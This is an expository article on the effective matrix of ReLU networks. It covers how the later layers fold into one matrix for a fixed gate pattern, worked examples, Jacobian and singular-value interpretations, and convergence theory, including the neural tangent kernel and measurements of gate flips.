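# Folding the later layers of a ReLU network into one effective matrix: uses and limits

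## How later layers fold into one matrix

In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden unit passes on the number it receives if that number is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. For any one input to the network, all the layers after a chosen hidden layer therefore act on that layer's numbers as a single matrix plus a constant. This effective matrix is used in proofs about how networks learn, in explanations of single predictions, in attacks that recover a network's weights from its outputs and, with some adjustment, in work on language models. It applies only to one pattern of passing and blocking units, so a different input, or a change made to the hidden layer itself, can change both the pattern and the matrix.

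In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued for ReLU units over the smoother activation functions then in common use. They also described the property that lets later layers fold into one matrix. The input determines which units are active, and as long as that set stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input. A large enough change in the input can change the set.

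### Layers, weights and gates

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers, the input x, into another, the output f(x), in a series of layers. Each layer l has a table of numbers, its weight matrix W_l, and a list of numbers, its biases b_l. The layer multiplies the list arriving from the layer before by W_l and adds b_l. The results are the pre-activations, one for each unit. Each pre-activation z then goes through the ReLU, which computes max(0, z), and the numbers that come out form the hidden activation h_l. With the input written as h_0 and with L hidden layers, the whole network is

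h_l = ReLU(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l) for l = 1, ..., L

f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}

The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs the logits, one raw score per class, which a softmax usually converts into probabilities. The later layers can be folded into one matrix only up to the logits, because the softmax is not piecewise linear.

Two layers that only multiply and add, with no ReLU between them, are equivalent to one such layer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows this by writing out the merged layer's parameters: the weight matrix is W_2 W_1 and the bias is W_2 b_1 + b_2. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a numerical check in which random data went through two such layers and through the merged one. The outputs agreed to within about 2 parts in 10^15, which is rounding error. Stacking any number of purely linear layers therefore gains nothing over using one. Only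 the ReLU's bend at zero stops a deep ReLU network from collapsing in the same way, and for a given input one can look up which side of the bend each unit is on.

That information is the unit's gate. The gate is on, written 1, if the pre-activation is positive, and off, written 0, otherwise. The gates of layer l for input x go on the diagonal of a matrix D_l(x) that is zero everywhere else. Multiplying by this gate matrix keeps the entries whose gates are on and erases the others, which is exactly what the ReLUs did. If the pre-activations are (1, -3, 3), the gates are on, off, on, and both the ReLUs and the gate matrix return (1, 0, 3). So for this input

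h_l = D_l(x) (W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)

with no ReLU left in the formula. Authors differ over a pre-activation of exactly zero. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, count the gate as on in that case, while Heinecke and Hwang (2019), in *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as off and point out that the choice makes no difference to the function, since a gate at zero passes zero either way.

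An input's activation pattern is the list of which gates are on and which are off. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network is one matrix plus one constant. Each region is convex with flat walls because, once the earlier gates are fixed, a linear inequality in the input determines whether a gate is on. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, use the stricter name activation region for such a set. They do so because two neighbouring patterns can give the same function, for instance when the only unit that distinguishes them has outgoing weights of zero.

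Sudjianto and colleagues drew the regions for a toy network with two inputs, a first hidden layer of two units and a second of four. The first layer cuts the square of possible inputs into four quadrants. In the quadrant where both first-layer gates are on, the second layer cuts the area further into 11 pieces. It cuts each of the two quadrants with one gate on into 5 pieces. In the last quadrant both gates are off, so the output is constant and the whole quadrant is one region, which brings the total to 22. Six gates could form 64 patterns, so most patterns never occur in this network. Alexandr and Montúfar report that the number of regions in larger networks can be up to exponential in the number of parameters.

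### Deriving the effective matrix

Choose a hidden layer l. The aim is to write the output in terms of h_l alone, and the easiest way is to start at the output and work backwards. The last step of the network reads

f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}

which already has the desired form for l = L: the matrix is W_{L+1} and the constant is b_{L+1}. Now replace h_L by its own formula, D_L (W_L h_{L-1} + b_L), and multiply out:

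f(x) = W_{L+1} D_L W_L h_{L-1} + W_{L+1} D_L b_L + b_{L+1}

This has the same form one layer further back. The matrix has gained the factor D_L W_L on its right, and the constant has gained a term for the biases of layer L. Repeating the substitution until h_l appears gives

f(x) = A_l(x) h_l(x) + c_l(x)

with the effective matrix

A_l(x) = W_{L+1} D_L(x) W_L ... D_{l+1}(x) W_{l+1}

and the effective bias

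c_l(x) = b_{L+1} + the sum, over k from l+1 to L, of A_k(x) D_k(x) b_k

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one layer's biases to the output. The biases of layer k pass through that layer's gates and then through the later layers, which A_k represents. A bias whose gate is off contributes nothing, so c_l depends on the input, as A_l does. Any attempt to divide the output among hidden units therefore has to account for c_l as well as A_l h_l.

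The formula leaves out D_l, the gate matrix of the chosen layer, because h_l already includes the effect of those gates. A_l has one row for each output and one column for each unit of layer l. It contains only the gates after layer l, and h_l fixes all of those, so two inputs that produce the same h_l have the same effective matrix. At l = L no gates remain, and the matrix is W_{L+1} for every input. Each step back towards the input adds a layer of gates, so the matrix can vary more. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs*, make this precise by measuring the variety of gate patterns across inputs as an entropy, and prove that the entropy of the remaining gates falls from layer to layer. At l = 0 the formula describes the whole network, which is the version most papers derive. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics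 of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, calls the matrix the effective weights, Ren and colleagues call it the equivalent weight matrix, and Sudjianto and colleagues speak of a local linear model.

Each entry of the matrix can also be written as a sum over paths. A path runs from unit j of layer l to output i through one unit in every layer between, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Alexandr and Montúfar show, for the map from the input x, that each entry equals the sum of the values of all paths on which every gate is on. Their example has two hidden layers of three units, with all three gates on in the first layer and two in the second. Six of the nine paths between an input and an output are therefore active, and each entry is a sum of six products. The same result holds for the map from h_l, except that the paths begin at layer l.

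### A worked example

This example uses the last two layers of a network without biases. The chosen hidden layer has two units, and its activation for some input is h = (2, 1). The next layer has three units with weight rows (1, -1), (-2, 1) and (1, 1). The single output has weights (2, 4, -1).

The three pre-activations are 2 - 1 = 1, -4 + 1 = -3, and 2 + 1 = 3. The first and third gates are on and the second is off, so the ReLUs output (1, 0, 3). The network's output is 2·1 + 4·0 - 1·3 = -1.

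For the effective matrix, drop the row whose gate is off and combine the other two with their output weights:

A = 2·(1, -1) - 1·(1, 1) = (1, -3)

Applied to h, the matrix gives 1·2 - 3·1 = -1, the same output. Its first entry is the sum of the weight products along two active paths, 2·1 and -1·1. A third path, through the second unit, would add 4·(-2) = -8, but that unit's gate is off.

In the table, the first hidden value stays at 2 while the second rises. The last column applies the frozen matrix (1, -3), the one for the original gates.

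| Hidden activation | Pre-activations | Gates | Network output | Frozen matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, -3, 3 | on, off, on | -1 | -1 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.5, -2.5, 3.5 | on, off, on | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| (2, 2) | 0, -2, 4 | off, off, on | -4 | -4 |
| (2, 3) | -1, -1, 5 | off, off, on | -5 | -7 |

At (2, 1.5) all three pre-activations have changed but no gate has, so the matrix found at (2, 1) still gives the right answer. At (2, 3) it is wrong by 2, because the first unit's pre-activation is now -1. The ReLU sets this to 0, but the frozen matrix multiplies it by the output weight 2, which adds -2 to the output. The correct matrix at this point uses only the third row, so it is (-1, -1) and gives -2 - 3 = -5.

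Biases add an effective bias to the folded map but otherwise change little. If the three units have biases 0, 1 and -1 and the output has a bias of 3, the pre-activations at h = (2, 1) become 1, -2 and 2. The gates don't change, so A is still (1, -3). The network's output is 2·1 - 1·2 + 3 = 3. The effective bias is 3 from the output plus (-1)·(-1) = 1 from the third unit, which makes 4. Adding it to A·h = -1 gives the same output, 3. The second unit's bias doesn't contribute because its gate is off.

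### The matrix as a Jacobian

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its derivatives, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. A_l(x) is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to h_l, provided that no pre-activation after layer l is exactly zero. Under that condition, a small enough change in h_l leaves the signs of all later pre-activations unchanged. The gates, and therefore A_l and c_l, stay constant, so the derivative of A_l h_l + c_l with respect to h_l is A_l. In the example, the entry -3 means that the output falls by 3 for each unit increase in the second hidden value.

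The derivative does not exist on a wall between regions. Along the line in the table, the output falls at a rate of 3 until the second hidden value reaches 2 and at a rate of 1 just after, so there is no single slope at 2. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that the walls have zero volume in the space of inputs, so a randomly drawn input lies off them with probability 1, or very nearly 1 on a computer with finite precision. The paper also shows where the effective matrix sits in the more familiar Jacobian with respect to the input, which has three factors: A_l on the left, D_l in the middle, and on the right the product of the weight and gate matrices from the input up to the pre-activations of layer l.

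Because A_l is a Jacobian, ordinary deep-learning software can compute it without forming any of the large matrix products, using the same backward pass that computes derivatives during training. In the example, the pass starts from the output weights (2, 4, -1). The gates set the second entry to zero, leaving (2, 0, -1), and multiplying by the layer's weight rows gives 2·(1, -1) - 1·(1, 1) = (1, -3). In a deeper network, these two steps repeat for each layer down to l+1. Each backward pass yields one row of A_l, which corresponds to one output. A classifier with a thousand classes therefore needs a thousand passes for the full matrix, but only one for a single logit or the difference between two logits. To find A_l v for a single direction v in the hidden layer, one can pass v forward through the later weights, applying the recorded gates and omitting the biases.

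Studies usually describe the matrix by its singular values. The matrix maps the sphere of length-1 vectors in the hidden layer to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is the most the output can move for a change of length 1 in h_l while the gates stay fixed. The Frobenius norm measures the matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and it counts the independent directions in which the output can respond.

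With a single output, the matrix is one row and has one singular value, so we add a second output to the example, with weights (1, 0, 1). At h = (2, 1), the second output's row is (1, -1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0), so the effective matrix has rows (1, -3) and (2, 0). Its singular values are about 3.26 and 1.84, and its Frobenius norm is about 3.74. At (2, 3), where only the third gate is on, the rows are (-1, -1) and (1, 1). The singular values are 2 and 0, because only one combination of the two hidden values can affect the outputs. In general, the rank of A_l cannot exceed the number of gates that are on in any later layer.

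### What one gate flip changes

When a gate changes state, the effective matrix jumps by a rank-one matrix. In the two-output example, the old matrix minus the new one has rows (2, -2) and (1, -1). Both are multiples of (1, -1), the weight row of the unit whose gate flipped, and the multipliers 2 and 1 are that unit's weights to the two outputs. The difference has rank one because it is a column of multipliers times a single row.

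The same holds at any depth. Suppose that unit j of layer k flips, with k greater than l, and that no other gate does. The product for A_l contains D_k exactly once, and D_k changes only in its j-th diagonal entry. Everything to the left of D_k is A_k, and everything to its right carries h_l forward to the pre-activations of layer k. The change in A_l is therefore

(column j of A_k) × (row j of W_k D_{k-1} W_{k-1} ... D_{l+1} W_{l+1})

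The column gives unit j's effect on each output, and the row gives the effect of each unit of layer l on unit j. Abad and colleagues derive this for the Jacobian with respect to the input and use it to extract weights. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove for networks with one hidden layer and no biases that a given unit's flip changes the matrix by the same amount wherever in the input space it happens. With more hidden layers this is not guaranteed, because both the column and the row can depend on other gates.

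For one hidden layer, Alexandr and Montúfar show that the matrices of two activation patterns differ by a matrix whose rank is at most the number of gates on which the patterns disagree. In their example, the patterns on-on-on-off and off-on-on-on disagree on two gates, so their matrices differ by a matrix of rank at most 2. The same bound holds for deeper networks, because switching one gate at a time in the formula turns the first pattern into the second, and each switch adds a matrix of rank at most one. Flipping a few gates in a wide network can therefore change A_l in only a few directions, although the change may be large.

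The output stays continuous when the matrix jumps. The flipping unit has pre-activation z = r·h_l + s, where r is the row in the formula above and s is the biases' contribution. Let a be the column in that formula. When the gate is on, the unit adds a·z to the output, with a times r·h_l coming through the effective matrix and a times s through the effective bias. When the gate is off, it adds nothing. The gate flips at z = 0, where a·z is also zero, so the effective matrix and bias from either side give the same output on the wall. The table shows this at (2, 2), where the old matrix (1, -3) and the new matrix (-1, -1) both give -4.

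The same expression gives the error of a frozen matrix after a single flip. If the gate has gone from on to off, the frozen output still includes a·z, which is exactly the error. In the example, a = 2 and z = -1, so the frozen output is too low by 2. The error is zero at the wall and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it, at least until another gate flips. How large it becomes in trained networks, for changes of the size researchers make, has to be measured.

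### Convolutions, skip connections, pooling and normalisation

Most other parts of practical networks fit the same formula as the fully connected layers used so far. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, slides a small set of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Weighted sums are linear, so the layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which is very large and mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated throughout. There is no need to write the matrix out, because the backward pass has the same effect.

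A skip connection adds a block's input to its output. If the block acts as a matrix B for the current gates, the block and the skip connection together act as I + B, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Ye describes residual networks, which consist largely of such blocks, this way. If a ReLU follows the addition, its gate matrix multiplies the sum from the left. Without that ReLU, two blocks in a row give (I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2 B_1. These terms correspond to the direct route, the routes through each block alone and the route through both.

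Max-pooling shrinks an image representation by keeping only the largest number in each small patch. For a given input, it acts as a selection matrix with a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest entry. Ren and colleagues treat max-pooling as another kind of gating layer alongside ReLU. The activation pattern must then record which entry is largest in each patch as well as the ReLU gates, and new walls appear where two entries tie for the largest. Average pooling replaces each patch with its mean, so it is the same matrix for every input and adds no walls.

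Batch normalisation needs more care because it works differently in training and in use. It rescales each unit's pre-activation z by subtracting a mean m, dividing by a standard deviation s, multiplying by a learned factor g and adding a learned shift t. In training, m and s come from the batch of examples that the network is processing at that moment, so the result for one example depends on the others. Ye lists normalisation among the components that break the algebra of effective weights, and for batch normalisation in training that is right. At test time m and s are stored constants, and the operation becomes

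g (z - m) / s + t

This multiplies z by the fixed number g/s and adds a fixed number. Both steps can be folded into the neighbouring layer by multiplying the unit's weight row by g/s and replacing its bias b with g (b - m)/s + t. The result is an ordinary ReLU network, so the derivation applies without change. Layer normalisation, by contrast, computes its mean and standard deviation from the current example even at test time, so Ye's objection still applies to it. The activation functions GELU, SiLU and tanh present a similar obstacle because, as *The Sign Code* (2026) points out, they have no piecewise-linear structure.

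### Exact at a point, exact in a region, approximate beyond

The statement that the later layers "are" a matrix can mean three things, and they are not equally safe.

At the input x, f(x) = A_l(x) h_l(x) + c_l(x) is an identity. It holds for every ReLU network and every input, so no experiment could refute it. It is not very informative by itself, because other matrices also give the right output at x. In the worked example, (1, -3) applied to (2, 1) gives -1, but so do (0, -1) and (-1, 1). The effective matrix differs from these alternatives because it comes from the gates and therefore continues to work for nearby inputs.

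The equation stays exact, with the same matrix and constant, for every hidden activation that leaves the later gates unchanged, so we can calculate how far the activation can move before a gate flips. In the example, the first gate is on when the first hidden value exceeds the second. Since hidden activations are never negative, that condition also settles the other two gates, so the matrix (1, -3) is exact throughout the wedge where the first value is larger. The shortest distance from (2, 1) to the edge of the wedge is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the matrix stays exact after any smaller change, whatever its direction. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) contains the general version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer: inside any ball around a point that is smaller than the gate margin, every pre-activation keeps its sign. In some directions,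 the matrix stays exact over much larger changes. Without biases, multiplying h by any positive number multiplies every later pre-activation by the same number and flips no gates, so the matrix that is exact at (2, 1) is also exact at (200, 100).

Outside the region, the frozen matrix is only an approximation. Because the network is continuous, the approximation is good just across the boundary, but nothing guarantees its accuracy for larger changes, which many experiments on hidden layers make. One common experiment sets a hidden unit to zero to measure its contribution. According to the matrix (1, -3), the first hidden unit contributes 2 to the output of -1 and the second contributes -3, which suggests that removing the first unit would leave -3. But when the network is given h = (0, 1), the pre-activations are -1, 1 and 1. The first gate turns off and the second turns on, so the output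 is 4 - 1 = 3 instead of the predicted -3.

The dependence on gates is also why a ReLU network is still nonlinear. A linear function maps the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their outputs. In the example, the outputs at (2, 1) and (2, 3) are -1 and -5, so a linear function would give -3 at (2, 2), but the actual output is -4. Heinecke and Hwang likewise stress that the diagonal matrices in the formula are functions of the data and are not set in advance. Both factors in A_l(x) h_l(x) therefore change with x. The vector changes continuously, while the matrix stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps.

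## What is proved for random and very wide networks

Each training update adjusts the weights in the effective matrix and may also flip gates. Proofs about ReLU networks are hard because the gates change abruptly, while the weights change gradually. Early theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that gates are random and independent of the input. Later work proved that a version of this assumption holds before training starts, and that training can succeed in a wide enough network while only a small share of the gates flip.

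### Gates assumed independent of the input

By 2014, researchers had noticed that large networks trained from different random starts usually perform about equally well, although training could in principle stop at any of many local minima (weight settings that no small change improves). Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They wrote the output as a sum over active paths and treated each path as active at random, with the same probability ρ for every path, whatever the input.

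Averaging over this variable replaces every switch with the number ρ, so the effective matrix from the input becomes ρ times the product of the weight matrices and is the same for every input. In the worked example, with ρ = 1/2, the averaged matrix is half of 2·(1, -1) + 4·(-2, 1) - 1·(1, 1), which is (-3.5, 0.5). For the input (2, 1), it gives -6.5, whereas the network's output is -1.

Choromanska and colleagues needed to assume further that each path receives its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many paths start from the same input. They also assumed that most weights are redundant, that the remaining ones are spread evenly over the network, and that together they lie on a sphere. Under these assumptions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly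 aligned spins. Known results on spin glasses then imply that the lowest local minima of a large network lie in a band just above the global minimum, and that the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The paper describes its assumptions as "possibly unrealistic" but reports simulations in which real networks behave similarly.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, reached a stronger conclusion from two of the original seven assumptions: all paths are active with the same probability ρ, and their activity is independent of the inputs and the weights. The averaged output divided by ρ is then exactly that of a deep linear network, which has no ReLUs. For deep linear networks with squared error, and under mild conditions on the data, Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point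 is a saddle. With more than one hidden layer, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, which makes them harder to escape. Under the independence assumption, these results also hold for the ReLU model.

Kawaguchi also explained that the assumption is unrealistic because it implies that a path's activation does not depend on the data, whereas in a real ReLU network the data and the weights determine it completely. In the earlier spin-glass version, the training targets had also dropped out of the formula, so the loss did not depend on what the network was supposed to learn. Kawaguchi's version keeps the targets, but it squares the error of the averaged output. Averaging the squared error instead would add the variance of the output over the random gates, which also depends on the weights, and the reduction to a linear network would fail. The conclusion does not carry over to real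 networks either. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, cite a proof by Yun and colleagues that even small nonlinearities in the activation function create bad local minima.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) continued work on the spin-glass connection in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*. They called the assumptions "very strong" and tested the approach by removing the restriction to ReLUs. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) partly defends the assumptions on the grounds that Gaussian and independence assumptions are common in the theory of complicated systems, and that some important features of real networks may survive them. It also argues that a correspondence that held only for ReLUs would have little relevance to practice,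 where other activation functions are common, but one that gave identical conclusions for every activation function would miss the effect of this choice on training.

### Fair coins at random weights

*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves a result about the Jacobian between any two layers of a ReLU network at one fixed input, before training, when the weights are still random. This Jacobian has the same probability distribution as a product in which every gate is a fair coin flip, independent of the other gates and of the weights, provided that each output also receives a random sign. The random signs do not affect the singular values. The result is exact for every width and depth, provided that the weights are drawn independently from one distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and has no atoms,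 meaning that no single value has positive probability. The biases must also be symmetric about zero and free of atoms.

The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming weights leaves the distribution of the random network unchanged but flips the unit's gate, so the gate is on with probability 1/2. The reversal also changes the sign of the unit's weight row in the matrix product, which could make the gate and the weights dependent. A second random sign, applied to the unit's outgoing weights, removes this dependence. Units in the last layer have no outgoing weights, so random signs remain there. If a linear output layer follows, with random weights distributed symmetrically about zero, its weights absorb those signs, and the effective matrix A_l itself has the coin-flip distribution.

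Hanin and Nica replaced each gate with a fair coin flip and calculated how much a random network stretches or shrinks a fixed direction. With suitable scaling, the logarithm of the squared length of the Jacobian times that direction is approximately Gaussian, with variance β. For Gaussian weights, β is five times the sum of 1/width over the layers. Twenty layers of 100 units give β = 1, so one standard deviation corresponds to a squared length about 2.7 times larger or smaller than the typical one. With 1,000 units per layer, β is 0.1 and the factor is about 1.4. The ratio of depth to width therefore determines how much the effective matrix's stretching varies across random initializations. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from fair-coin gates and proves that, at fixed depth and large width, a broad class of random weight matrices gives the same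 Jacobian norm as independent Gaussian weights.

The equivalence is much weaker than the older assumption because it concerns one input at a time. Two similar inputs agree on most gates. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) show in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* that, for one hidden layer with Gaussian weights and biases, the expected share of gates on which two inputs disagree is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after a constant coordinate is added to each for the bias. At 18 degrees, this share is 10%. If separate coin flips set the gates for each input, the expected share would be half at any angle. The equivalence also averages over random weights, whereas a loss surface compares specific weight settings, so the equivalence does not justify the spin-glass argument. It also need not hold once training has fitted the weights to data.

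### Following the gates through training

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, dropped the independence assumption and bounded how many of the actual gates can flip. Their network has L trained hidden layers of m units each and d outputs. The n training inputs have length 1 and are at least δ apart. The weights start as independent Gaussians, with variance 2/m between hidden layers and 1/d in the output layer. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, adjusts the hidden layers to reduce the squared error. The input and output layers keep their random weights in the main proof, but the result extends to training all layers.

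The central object in the proof is what the paper calls the backward matrix, which for layer l is A_{l-1} in the notation used here. It matters because the gradient contains the effective matrix:

gradient for W_l = the sum, over training inputs x_i, of D_l(x_i) A_l(x_i)^T e_i h_{l-1}(x_i)^T

Here e_i is the output minus the target, and ^T turns rows into columns. A_l^T carries the output error back to layer l, D_l applies that layer's gates, and h_{l-1} is the layer's input.

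In the worked example, suppose the target for h = (2, 1) is 0, so the error is -1. The gated output weights are again (2, 0, -1). Multiplying them by the error gives (-2, 0, 1), and multiplying each entry by (2, 1) gives the gradients for the three weight rows, (-4, -2), (0, 0) and (2, 1). The second unit's gate is off, so its weights don't change. A step of size 0.04 against the gradient changes the other two rows to (1.16, -0.92) and (0.92, 0.96). Their pre-activations become 1.4 and 2.8, and the output is 2·1.4 - 2.8 = 0. One step was enough to reach the target because no gate flipped, so the output stayed linear in this layer's weights.

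In a deep network, the effective matrix could grow or shrink exponentially with depth, making the gradient useless, or so many gates could flip that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of a step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues address the first problem by studying the random starting weights. Multiplying a vector by one random weight matrix roughly doubles its squared length, and the ReLUs then remove about half of that, so hidden activations keep a length of about 1 at every depth. For the backward matrix, a simple layer-by-layer bound is too loose, because each gated weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2 and the bound for 20 layers would be about a million times too large. Their more careful argument shows that the spectral norm of the backward matrix is at most of order √(m/d), the same order as that of the output layer's matrix alone. Products of gated weight matrices within the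 hidden layers have norm at most of order √L. They also show that inputs at least δ apart remain separated by an amount of order δ at every layer.

If each weight matrix moves by at most w in spectral norm from its random start, where w is small compared with an inverse power of the depth L, then at most order m w^(2/3) L gates flip in each layer, and the bounds on the backward matrix still hold. This is true for every change up to that size, which matters because the weights that training reaches depend on the random start in ways that are hard to track.

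A rough count explains the exponent. At initialization, the m pre-activations of a layer form a vector whose length is of order 1, so a typical pre-activation has size about 1/√m. Suppose the weight change shifts this vector by a length of w. For a given s, about sm units start within s/√m of zero, and any of them may flip. A unit farther from zero can flip only if its pre-activation shifts by more than s/√m, and a total shift of length w allows at most m w²/s² such units. The two counts are equal when s = w^(2/3), and each is then m w^(2/3). The factor L allows for shifts that build up through earlier layers. For w = 0.001, the count is 1% of the layer's units, before the factor L and the constant.

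Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, near the starting weights, where few gates flip, the squared size of the gradient is at least of order δm/(dn²) times the loss. The gradient therefore cannot vanish until the loss does, and the neighbourhood contains no poor local minima or saddles. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the contributions of different training inputs don't cancel, which requires the separation δ. Gate flips still prevent the loss from being smooth, so the usual guarantee that a small step lowers it does not apply. The paper instead uses a weaker inequality with an extra error term for the flips. This term matters relatively less as the width grows, and in a wide enough network each step lowers the loss by a constant factor. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε is polynomial in n, L and 1/δ and logarithmic in 1/ε. Similar results hold for stochastic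 gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, for classification, and for convolutional and residual networks.

These results require the weights to stay near their starting values throughout training, which they do if the network is wide enough. The total movement w is at most 1/√m times a polynomial in n and 1/δ, while the radius within which the bounds hold hardly depends on m. In a wide enough network, gradient descent therefore reaches almost zero training error before the weights leave that radius. Such small movements are enough because the effective matrix has norm √(m/d), so a weight change of order 1/√m can change the output by an amount that does not shrink with width. Putting w = 1/√m into the flip bound gives at most order m^(2/3) flips per layer. The number of flips can therefore grow with width, but their share of the layer's gates is at most of order m^(-1/3).

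### The neural tangent kernel

A network whose weights barely move during training behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which describes this model. For a network f with one output, the kernel of two inputs x and x' is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x') with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. If the kernel stays constant, training follows a linear equation that one can solve exactly.

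The gradient formula shows how the kernel depends on the effective matrix. Layer l contributes the product of two numbers:

(h_{l-1}(x) · h_{l-1}(x')) × (D_l(x) A_l(x)^T · D_l(x') A_l(x')^T)

The first number is large when the layer receives similar activations for both inputs, and the second is large when the gates pass the output error back to the same units. In the worked example before the update, the kernel for (2, 1) with itself is 5 × 5 = 25, and a step of 0.04 changed the output there by 0.04 × 25 = 1. For (2, 1) and (2, 3), the first number is 7. Only the third gate is on for both inputs, so the second number is 1 and the kernel is 7 × 1 = 7. The same step should therefore raise the output at (2, 3) by 0.04 × 7 = 0.28, and the updated weights change it from -5 to -4.72.

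This linearity in the weights differs from the linearity behind the effective matrix. With frozen gates, the output is linear in any one hidden activation but not in all the weights together, because it is still a product of several weight matrices. The kernel description requires that few gates flip and that the weights change so little that products of changes in different layers are negligible.

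Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues give bounds for finite width m. If the weights move by at most w, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the relative change in the kernel is at most of order w^(1/3) L³, and the output differs from that of the linear model by at most order L³ w^(4/3) √m. When w is of order 1/√m, the bound on the output difference falls as m^(-1/6), so halving it requires 64 times the width.

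### Two layers, and performance on new data

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues proved convergence for a network with one hidden layer, where the role of the gates is easier to see. They trained only the hidden weights and set the output weights to random signs. The kernel of two training inputs is their inner product times the share of hidden units whose gates are on for both. The kernel values for all pairs of the n training inputs form an n-by-n matrix. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix stays above some positive number, the training error falls exponentially. At random weights and large width, the eigenvalue meets this condition whenever no two inputs are parallel, so they only had to show that training doesn't change the matrix much.

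With inputs of length 1, a unit whose weight vector moves by at most R can change its gate only if its initial pre-activation was smaller than R in size. For standard Gaussian weights, this has probability at most about 0.8R. R shrinks as 1/√m, so the expected share of changed gates does too. This is faster than the m^(-1/3) rate for deep networks, because Du and colleagues can bound the movement of each unit separately and have no earlier trained layers to account for. In their experiments with 1,000 random inputs and random targets, the share of changed gates fell as the width grew.

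Zero training error does not imply low error on new data, since these theorems also apply to random labels. Cao and Gu bounded the test error of deep networks in binary classification. Their bound has three parts: twice a smoothed version of the training error, a term of order Lτ√(m/n), and a term of order L⁴τ^(4/3)√(m log m), where τ is the distance of the weights from their starting values. The last term comes from treating the network as linear in its weights. If τ is of order 1/√m, the middle term does not depend on width and the last one falls roughly as m^(-1/6).

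But the distance τ also depends on the data. If the only assumption is that the inputs are separated, the bound does not improve as the number of examples grows. Cao and Gu point out that this is unavoidable, since no classifier can beat an error rate of 1/2 on labels decided by coin flips. They add an assumption about the labels, for example that a very wide random one-hidden-layer network of a certain kind can separate the two classes with a clear margin. Reaching a test error of ε then takes on the order of ε^(-4) examples and a width of order ε^(-14). For an error of 10%, these powers are 10,000 and 10^14, before factors for depth and margin.

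### How far gates move in finite networks

The widths these proofs require are impractical. The two-layer theorem requires a width of order n^6/(λ^4 p^3), where n is the number of training examples, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at infinite width, and p is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n^6 alone is 10^18. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly in practice. They attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's bend. They also note that practical training often moves the weights beyond the radius their theory covers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they still found that the gradient remained large and that following it lowered the loss, so the conclusion may also hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

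The more basic limitation is that a network in this regime learns like a kernel method, with features that its random starting weights largely determine. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that a three-layer residual network can provably learn functions that no kernel method learns as efficiently. A theory in which almost no gates change cannot explain that advantage.

Chaudhari and Moura measured gate flips at finite width in a network with one hidden layer. They trained only the biases, so the effective matrix from the input could change only through flips. This makes the theory unusually simple, because the kernel of two inputs is then proportional to the number of gates that are on for both. They prove that the number of flips per input over a fixed training time grows at most as √m. They also trained networks of four widths on 30 inputs for 3,000 steps. The last column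 of the table compares the trained network's test predictions with those of a model whose gates stay at their initial values.

| Width | Flipped gates per input | Share flipped | Relative change in kernel | Difference from fixed-gate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

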